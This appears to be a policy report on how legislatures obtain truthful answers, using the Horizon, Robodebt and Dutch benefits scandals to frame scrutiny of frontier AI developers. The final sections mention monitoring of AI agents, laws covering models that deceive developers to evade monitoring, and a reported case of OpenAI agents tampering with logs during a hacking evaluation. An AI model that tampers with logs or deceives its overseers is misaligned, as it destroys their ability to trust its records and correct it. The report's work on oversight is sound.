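| The government is closely monitoring frontier models. | Neither. Monitoring is not a discussion. |
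| The AI Security Institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and tests the most capable models before deployment. | Neither. It mentions Anthropic but not the pause or the US government. |
| The Prime Minister wants international agreement on four guardrails and will put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. | Neither. This is British policy. |
| The institute will publish details of technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. | Neither. |
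| The UK will continue to work with the US and others on safe AI. | Neither. It concerns the future. |

Elmore answered neither part of Reed's question. Reed had asked whether discussions took place, so a "yes" or "no" to each part would have been enough. The reply was evasive rather than an open refusal, because Elmore neither declined to answer nor gave a reason for withholding the information.

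The sentence about the G7 comes closest. A reader might take it as a hint that the Foreign Secretary had raised these matters with the Americans there, and could label the reply Implicit. General seems a better label, because "AI safety risks" could include almost anything. If Anthropic announced its pause after 10 November, ministers could not have discussed it at that meeting. CLARITY's annotators found it very difficult to distinguish Implicit replies from General ones, but whichever label is chosen here, Reed still cannot say whether either discussion took place.

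Alvarez and Morrier's model might well give the reply a good score, because the reply mentions the United States, Anthropic, frontier models and safety, which would make it fairly easy to match to the question. Rogers and Norton's experiments suggest that a listener could also have missed the evasion if Elmore had given the same reply aloud. But on the parliamentary website the question appears directly above the answer, and anyone who reads both carefully can see the evasion.

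There may be an innocent explanation. Elmore's officials had three days, and another department leads on AI policy, so they may have assembled the reply from approved lines without finding out whom the Foreign Secretary had spoken to. They also called the AI Security Institute an "Institution", which suggests they did not check the reply carefully. But as officials in the Foreign Secretary's own department, they were best placed to find out about those conversations.

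Elmore's evasion leaves Reed one advantage, because a refusal on security grounds might have blocked further questions to the department on the subject. Reed can still repeat each part as a separate question and ask for the date of any discussion by the Foreign Secretary or his officials.

### A letter without its question

Narayan's letter to Byrne of 23 September (Narayan, 2026) is harder to code. It answered a letter of 16 September, which the committee does not appear to have published. Narayan denied that he had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed his article from *The Times*. He also welcomed the committee's work, agreed that advanced AI deserved scrutiny, and wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

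If Byrne asked only whether Narayan had sent such a letter, the reply was explicit, though the denial was narrowly worded, and the article was a helpful extra. If he asked which interventions ministers were considering or when they would decide, Narayan's reply to that part was General at best. The same reply could therefore be a full answer or an evasion, depending on the question. Committees should publish their own letters beside the replies so that outsiders can judge whether a minister has answered.

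The vague sentence about interventions may also have been accurate, since ministers were still undecided at the October hearing. "We have not decided, and we have no date for a decision" would have been a clear answer in September and more useful to the committee.

### When not answering is reasonable

People tend to be evasive when every direct answer would harm them. Janet Bavelas and her colleagues developed this explanation in the 1980s, and Bull later applied it to political interviews. Reed's question may have put the Foreign Office in this position. "Yes" might have annoyed the Americans by revealing a private conversation, while "no" would have suggested that the Foreign Secretary had ignored an important development.

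Diplomats need some privacy. If Britain were quietly encouraging Washington to adopt a power to halt AI development, publicity could help opponents of the idea. But Reed asked only whether discussions had taken place, not what anyone had said. Elmore could have replied that the government does not disclose the subjects of private talks with allies. Reed would have learned no more about the talks, but he would have known that the department was withholding the information and why. That answer would have been somewhat awkward, since Elmore was willing to name AI as a subject at the G7.

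Security can also be a good reason to withhold information. If the institute has found a way to make a model produce instructions for a weapon, a minister should not describe the method in a published answer. Security rarely justifies withholding the date of a test or the number of models tested. When it does, a consistent policy of openly refusing to answer protects the secret as well as evasion would, and members then know to ask for the material in private.

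Uncertainty is different because the respondent has nothing to withhold. No developer can give an exact probability that its next model will escape human control, and a member who demands one will get either a guess or a speech that doesn't answer the question. CLARITY classes both "I don't know" and a refusal as clear non-replies, which is accurate in that neither gives the questioner the information she asked for. But a committee should record the two separately, because admitting ignorance can be the competent reply.

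Loaded questions give respondents their best excuse for not answering directly. Onwurah's letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, treated Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic as a clear conflict of interest, so a minister who answered its questions might have seemed to accept that there was one. McDonald still replied in detail.

A respondent can also reject the premise openly and still answer. In Canada, an opposition member asked the public safety minister, Bill Blair, for the source of a claim the member considered disproved, that half of crime guns came from within the country. Blair replied that some of the member's facts were wrong, gave figures from his time as Toronto's police chief, and explained that the disputed number had come from his successor, who had since revised it. The exchange has one of the five highest scores in Alvarez and Morrier's data.

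## Wrong official answers about government computer systems

A confident wrong answer may persuade a legislator to stop asking, whereas an evasive one gives her a reason to ask again. In Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, legislators spent years asking about computerised systems that took money from innocent people, while ministers and officials assured them that the systems were accurate, lawful or fair. Later inquiries obtained internal emails, memos and legal advice, so we can now compare many of those answers with what people inside the organisations knew.

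Some respondents lied. Others believed the false answers they gave, usually because officials or a supplier had misinformed them. Readers of the official record cannot tell which answers were lies, but the threat of punishment deters only respondents who know their answer is false. When a respondent has been misinformed, a committee has to find out where the answer came from.

### Horizon

The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted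 and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

James Arbuthnot, a Conservative MP whose constituent had been convicted, wrote to the business secretary in late 2009. A junior minister replied that Horizon was a matter for the Post Office. In May 2010 the junior minister's successor, Ed Davey, gave much the same reason for refusing to meet Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who had organised the victims. The two met that October, and Davey later passed on the Post Office's assurance that the system was robust.

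Meanwhile, the Post Office was avoiding a proper investigation. In August 2010 a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report that listed only reasons to trust Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and might have to stop prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system. Three months later Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmistress, went to prison for theft.

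In June 2012 Paula Vennells, the chief executive, told a group of MPs that the Post Office had won every prosecution involving Horizon. This was untrue, because juries had acquitted several subpostmasters. Under pressure from Arbuthnot and his colleagues, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 found no system-wide problem so far, but recorded that the Post Office had admitted to two defects affecting 76 branches. On 9 July the minister, Jo Swinson, emphasised the more reassuring finding to the Commons.

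Six days later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer had known about bugs in Horizon but failed to mention them when he gave expert evidence in prosecutions. The Post Office did not show this advice to Parliament or to the people the engineer's evidence had helped to convict.

On 3 February 2015 Vennells told the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee that investigations had so far found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. At the same hearing, Ian Henderson of Second Sight complained that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files that his firm needed. Members could see that the two accounts conflicted, but they did not have the files. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in March, and Parliament dissolved for an election eight weeks after the hearing.

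An email that Vennells sent while preparing for the hearing shows how an organisation can misinform its own witness. She asked colleagues for "the true answer" on whether anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, but also told them that she needed to say it was not possible. Fujitsu's staff could do it, and the consultancy Deloitte had warned the Post Office about this in 2014.

Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. Unlike the committee, the court made the Post Office disclose Fujitsu's log of known errors, and it heard Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, describe how staff had changed branch data remotely. In December 2019, ten years after Arbuthnot's letter, the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

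A public inquiry began in 2020 and gained the power to compel evidence in June 2021, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in the first volume of his report that senior people had known of bugs in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. According to the Post Office's chair, Railton, in *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion in compensation.

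The first volume covers the victims and their compensation. Five more will cover the decisions behind the scandal. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July that he was still some months from finishing them. He has to warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. Vennells told the inquiry in 2024 that she had been too trusting. The inquiry has not yet published its conclusion on what she knew when she answered MPs.

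### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover welfare payments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The system divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove, sometimes years later, that she had earned nothing in those fortnights.

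Officials knew about the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated manually. Both facts appear in an official summary of the later Royal Commission report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

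In January 2015 the social services officials objected again. The human services officials responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The revised version stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". It went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March 2015, and the committee approved it.

By the end of 2016, thousands of people were complaining, and in February 2017 the Senate began an inquiry. The Department of Human Services told senators and the public that it had not changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. In June the committee recommended that the government suspend the scheme until it had made the process fair, but the government refused.

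By then the government could cite the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and had concluded in an April report that the scheme was consistent with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior social services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Ombudsman's report therefore made the government's answers more credible, when it should have helped senators to test them.

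The Senate might also have learned of the problem from tribunal decisions. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in five cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people outside the cases knew about his rulings.

The scheme began to collapse in 2019, when two women went to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the debt of the first, Madeleine Masterton, so the court did not need to rule. The government conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The Solicitor-General had advised in September that parts of the method were unlawful, and in November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

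A second Senate inquiry, begun that July, spent much of the next three years trying to find out what legal advice the government had received. Ministers claimed public interest immunity, a ground for withholding documents whose release would harm the public. The committee was "not convinced", according to InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret*, but it could not get the advice. The Australian Senate records that the committee's final report, in May 2022, recommended only a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers.

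A new government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission that August. In under a year, the commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and questioned 115 witnesses. The documents included legal advice on Masterton's case, dated 27 March 2019. In *Question without notice*, Labor MP Alison Byrnes pointed out that the Senate had tried and failed to get this advice. Byrnes had a political interest in embarrassing the previous government, but her contrast between the commission and the Senate is fair.

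The Royal Commission considered that it had become apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The scheme continued for almost three more years. According to Canberra Daily, it took more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

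The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims it if they were not entitled to it. From 2009 it took an "all or nothing" approach, so a parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €100 of her own contribution might have to repay the full amount. The law did not explicitly require this, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry.

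Computers mattered less in the Dutch case than in the British or Australian ones. Officials made many of the most damaging decisions themselves. A self-learning model selected applications for checking, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, but the inquiry's terms of reference excluded the model.

In 2014 the administration stopped payments to hundreds of families who used one childminding agency, a case known as CAF 11. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the administration, wrote a memo that identified its errors and recommended compensation. The managers of the benefits department rejected her advice. In August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in a report on 232 of the families.

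Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, then asked Eric Wiebes, the state secretary for finance, whether stopping payments and reclaiming money had harmed parents unnecessarily, and how many it had affected. Wiebes answered on 15 September 2017: "There is no evidence of that." He had read the Ombudsman's report, but his officials had not told him about Palmen's memo. He called his answer "idiotic" under oath three years later.

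Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, kept asking questions. When members asked in May 2018 about parents whom the administration had accused of malice or gross negligence, they got general replies. Officials had given those labels to between 25,000 and 35,000 people and could then refuse them an affordable repayment plan. In a later random check, the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases.

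Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor, long believed that CAF 11 was an isolated case. In June 2019, after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had questioned the administration, he learned that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. He decided to compensate them but asked an outside committee to advise on how to do it, and the first payments came only late in the year. Seizures and other forced repayments continued in similar cases until the House insisted in November that he suspend them.

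The House opened its inquiry in July 2020 and questioned ministers and officials under oath that November. Leijten was one of the inquiry committee's eight members. The government had withheld the most important parts of Palmen's memo, and sent the House the whole document only after a committee member read out the legal advice at a public hearing. The committee reported on 17 December. On 15 January 2021 the entire government resigned, two months before an election.

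DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that officials had by then labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters in the affair, and that some had lost their jobs, marriages and homes. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, which at €30,000 each would come to at least €600 million. The government had promised quick payments after years of delay, and its poor records probably made it harder to check who deserved them.

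### Who lied and who was misinformed

The clearest findings of deliberate deception in the three affairs concern officials who misled other parts of government. In addition to its finding against Wilson, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager in human services, intentionally misled social services officials who were working on the Robodebt proposal. It will not refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions they made to its investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

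The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Officials had told Morrison in February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation, but the paper for Cabinet in March said it did not. The Royal Commission had criticised him for not asking the obvious question of why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the criticism. AAP reported that, after the commission cleared him, he argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice and that the advice had been wrong.

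Both bodies may be right, because a minister can fail to check something he should have checked without being corrupt. Morrison could not be expected to recalculate welfare debts, but he didn't need technical knowledge to notice that a legal obstacle had disappeared within a few weeks.

Other ministers are harder to excuse. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found Christian Porter, Morrison's successor at social services, had misled the public about whether the scheme was fair and lawful. It also found that his department would probably have discovered the scheme was unlawful if he had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017. The Commission criticised Stuart Robert, who defended the scheme in 2019, more severely for citing debt figures that he knew could not be right.

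The Royal Commission finally obtained the documents, but it could not use them to make equivalent findings about the answers ministers and officials had given senators. To protect free debate, Australian law prevents courts and royal commissions from using what people say in Parliament to question their honesty.

Wiebes was partly misinformed, since nobody told him about Palmen's memo. But he had read an Ombudsman's report that contradicted his answer. He seems to have approved the answer without checking it against what he already knew. There is no finding that he set out to deceive Omtzigt.

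Dutch ministers complained to the inquiry that a "layer of loam" in the tax administration had stopped information from reaching them. The inquiry agreed that the administration had informed ministers badly, but also found that the ministers had not asked probing questions. When officials told Wiebes and Snel that the administration had abandoned its group-based method in 2016, neither asked how many families the method had already harmed.

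British ministers relied heavily on what the Post Office, a government-owned company, told them about itself, and even one who doubted it had trouble learning the truth. Davey said in 2024 that it had lied to him and other ministers. Lucy Neville-Rolfe, a minister who became sceptical in 2015, pressed the Post Office's new chairman to look into the complaints. He commissioned a review from Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, who recommended further work on the convictions and on remote access to branch accounts. The Post Office did not show her Swift's report.

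### What the questions achieved

In each country, somebody had written down a serious warning before members received an important wrong answer.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | Clarke's advice, July 2013 | Legal advice, 2014 | Palmen's memo, March 2017 |
| Wrong answer | No evidence of miscarriages of justice, February 2015 | No change in how the department calculated debts, early 2017 | No evidence of unnecessary harm, September 2017 |
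| What broke the official account | A High Court ruling, December 2019 | A Federal Court case and the Solicitor-General's advice, late 2019 | Journalists, MPs and an outside advisory committee, 2019 |
| When the warning became public | Late 2020 | Late 2022 | Late 2020 |

Members mostly asked whether the system worked, whether it was lawful and whether it had harmed anyone. They could also have asked whether anyone in the organisation or advising it had given written advice that contradicted the answer, and on what date. Officials could then not have simply left out a warning they knew about, and a minister who didn't know of one would have had a reason to ask them.

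This would not have been foolproof. The Ombudsman did receive the 2014 Robodebt advice. According to the Royal Commission, it came with a false explanation that the plan had since changed, and officials withheld their instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. A committee should therefore also ask for the instructions and question the person who wrote the advice.

Even the wrong answers eventually proved useful. Wiebes had answered Omtzigt in writing, so the Dutch inquiry could question him about his exact words three years later. Australian senators also obtained numbers through estimates hearings, where they question officials about spending. In early 2019, in answer to a question from Greens senator Rachel Siewert, the Department of Human Services said that 2,030 people had died after receiving a Robodebt notice. The figure could not show how many deaths, if any,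 the scheme had caused, but it drew attention to the people the department had treated as debtors.

Questions also kept attention on the subject while victims gathered evidence. Arbuthnot's group persuaded the Post Office to hire Second Sight, whose work gave subpostmasters their first independent support. Pressure from the Dutch House achieved more, stopping forced repayments within weeks. The Dutch inquiry gave questions from journalists and members much of the credit for Snel's decision to compensate the families. British MPs had far less success before 2019, probably because proving a fault in Horizon required technical evidence that only Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

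Robodebt should have been easier to expose. Anyone with a year of payslips could show that averaging gave wrong answers, and a lawyer could compare the method with the statute. Victims and experts told senators this, but without the documents, senators could not prove that officials had known it all along.

Courts eventually helped in Britain and Australia, but they had also made matters worse. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and defendants had no access to Fujitsu's records. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. According to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), its senior judge, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later complained that the tax administration had told the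 court "a different story than actually happened" about repayment arrangements. Legislators who deferred to the judges would have been relying indirectly on the same bodies that answered their own questions.

Insiders were valuable sources, but legislators usually heard from them late. Roll spoke publicly in 2015, more than a decade after leaving Fujitsu. Palmen objected in writing in good time, but managers kept her objections within the administration. Legislators needed some way to reach such people while the systems were still doing harm.

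### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Fujitsu informed the Post Office, the Post Office informed the department, and the minister informed Parliament. Answers about frontier AI often pass similarly from a developer through officials to a minister. If the developer's engineers misunderstand a failure, everyone further along can repeat the mistake in good faith. A committee should ask the minister which records his officials have seen themselves and which statements they are only passing on.

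Dutch officials described CAF 11 as an isolated problem that they had already fixed. Narayan's assurance that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's AI incidents also sounds similar. The Dutch affair is no evidence against that assurance, but it suggests asking who searched for similar incidents and how far back they looked.

The comparison between Horizon and AI is weaker when it comes to victims. Subpostmasters knew their accounts showed shortfalls and could insist they had not taken the money. Hundreds of them across different constituencies had similar stories and could write to their MPs. An AI failure inside a developer's network may have no such victims, so legislators cannot wait for complaints as they could with Horizon.

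AI models also change much faster than these systems did. Post Office branches used the first version of Horizon for about ten years, and Robodebt relied on the same basic calculation throughout, so evidence from an early case still helped in a later one. By the time a court or inquiry establishes how one version of an AI model behaved, the developer may truthfully say that nobody uses it any more. A committee that learns of an incident should immediately ask the developer to preserve the model, its logs and the test environment.

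All three systems belonged to the state. Ministers could have ordered the two welfare schemes to stop, and the British government owned every share in the Post Office and had a representative on its board. Public ownership did not ensure truthful answers, but it made the eventual inquiries much easier. Almost all of the Robodebt documents came from the Australian government. An inquiry into an AI developer would have to get its documents from a private company, quite possibly one based abroad.

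The remedies may apply less well to frontier AI than the warnings do. In the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Catherine Holmes recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. This would have been enough for Robodebt, because its faulty rule can be stated in one sentence. But developers train frontier models on vast amounts of data instead of writing out rules for their behaviour, and even experts with the complete model cannot reliably predict what it will do. Holmes's proposal for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions suits frontier AI better, provided that the auditors can run their own tests and do not have to rely, as Australia's Ombudsman did, on explanations from the people they are investigating.

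## Checking what is said about frontier models

The judge who exposed Horizon's faults could compare the Post Office's assurances with Fujitsu's log of known errors. Legislatures have no such log for a frontier model. They have six kinds of partial evidence, most of which they can get only if the developer cooperates.

| Source | What it can establish | Who controls access | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
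| Developer's system card | Which tests the developer says it ran, and the scores | The developer | It leaves out bad results or the test conditions |
| Government testing body | What a model did in tests the developer did not design | The developer, sometimes its home government | It gets the model late or never |
| Outside evaluator | Whether internal evidence supports the developer's claims | The developer, by agreement | It cannot publish the evidence |
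| Incident report | That a particular failure happened, and when | The developer, within any limits set by law | Nobody noticed the failure, or it falls outside the definition |
| Whistleblower | What managers knew and decided | The employee, who may risk a job or a lawsuit | The employee saw only part of the company |
| Audit | Whether the company followed a set of rules | Usually the company, which hires the auditor | The rules are weak, or the auditor wants to keep the client |

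### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model, the tests it ran and the problems it found. It is the natural place for a committee to start because it puts the developer's specific, dated claims on record, although the developer chooses the tests and the wording.

The company may also have edited any outside opinion in the card. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before its launch on 1 September. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR then drafted a summary for the system card, and Anthropic had the chance to edit it. METR approved the final text, so the summary may be fair, but a reader of the card cannot see what Anthropic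 changed.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In August 2026 it publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

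Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and a legislator deciding how urgently to act would want to know which. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It had access to the private report and a good deal of other internal data when it reached these views.

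### The AI Security Institute's access

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs that they will exceed their instructions. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Ministers therefore did not have to rely on developers for this trend, which Narayan described to the House in September.

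The institute has to get the models from their developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro when the article appeared. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's launch announcement, which comes closest to an explanation. In it, Anthropic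 said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

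None of this establishes why the institute missed Mythos 5.1. The official described the request as American policy for every new frontier model, yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra by then. A committee could reasonably ask whether Anthropic was following an instruction, anticipating one, or making its own decision.

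On 12 October, the day before the Commons hearing, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems right, because the institute had missed at least one important model without any change in British law, and no British law would prevent that from happening again.

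Members of Parliament could not have learned about the gap from Narayan's statement of 7 September. It described the institute's work with developers before release, but did not mention that Anthropic had launched a model six days earlier without the institute's involvement. When ITPro asked about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the test of Astra and did not explain why the institute had missed the Anthropic model. Members should ask for a complete list of major releases, with the date the institute received each model, or "not received".

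American officials also check models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports British fears that only the US government would conduct such reviews. A select committee would then have to rely on whatever the US government chose to tell British ministers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

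METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good test of what an outside evaluator can add, because METR had far more access than a committee is likely to get. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October and METR's staffing as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

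METR's team held about 15 interviews and examined employee surveys, staffing figures, and data on training compute and on the performance of released and unreleased models. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely from data the company supplied.

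METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Suppose that the index used to rise by 10 points a year. The estimates that Bot Mutiny lists would then mean the following:

| Estimate | Multiple of the old rate | Points a year |
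|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 | 19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 15 to 28 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11 to 29 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 14 |

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one method, while the range below it shows how the estimate varies between methods. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

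METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, or about 7 of the extra 9 points in the example. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. However, it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

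### Why readers have to trust METR

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A member reading the public version can therefore see METR's estimates and some of the reasons for them, but cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. Another researcher who saw the same interviews and internal data might have guessed 50 per cent instead of 80, and might have had good reasons, but the member would have no way to decide between the two figures. In a letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.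 However, a company's agreement with an assessment of itself is not much of a check, and White declined to supply the missing material.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes donations and accepts no payment from developers, and it has published unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised, among other things, the size of the company's staff survey and how its questions were framed. METR had the evidence to do this because Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen of its questions.

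METR still depends on developers for access and free use of their models, although Anthropic invited it back after the criticism in May. More fundamentally, an honest evaluator can miss a document that nobody shows it, so METR would be poorly placed to catch a company that set out to deceive it.

Developers do not always need to redact so much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR was examining whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, so the evidence may have been less useful to competitors than details of how to speed up research.

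Legislators could depend less on one organisation by asking for a second assessment. The AI Security Institute could examine the same unredacted evidence as METR and write down its own estimates before learning METR's. Legislators could then use the level of agreement to help judge how reliable the estimates are, and neither body would have to publish a trade secret.

### Duties to disclose, report and audit

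A developer can end any of these arrangements, which is their remaining weakness. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure, but most of the sensitive material goes to officials.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who receives the information | What legislators see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public gets safety frameworks and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027; individual reports only if officials share them |
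| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The public gets safety frameworks; a new office in the financial regulator gets incident reports | The office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic right to the confidential material |
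| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The companies; what they must pass on is unclear | No legal right under the accord |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office also receives regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, so the law should reach research models that nobody plans to release.

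The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

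In July, OpenAI's agents tampered with logs during a hacking evaluation that was not designed to provoke deception. Whether the law required OpenAI to report the tampering therefore depends largely on whether it materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

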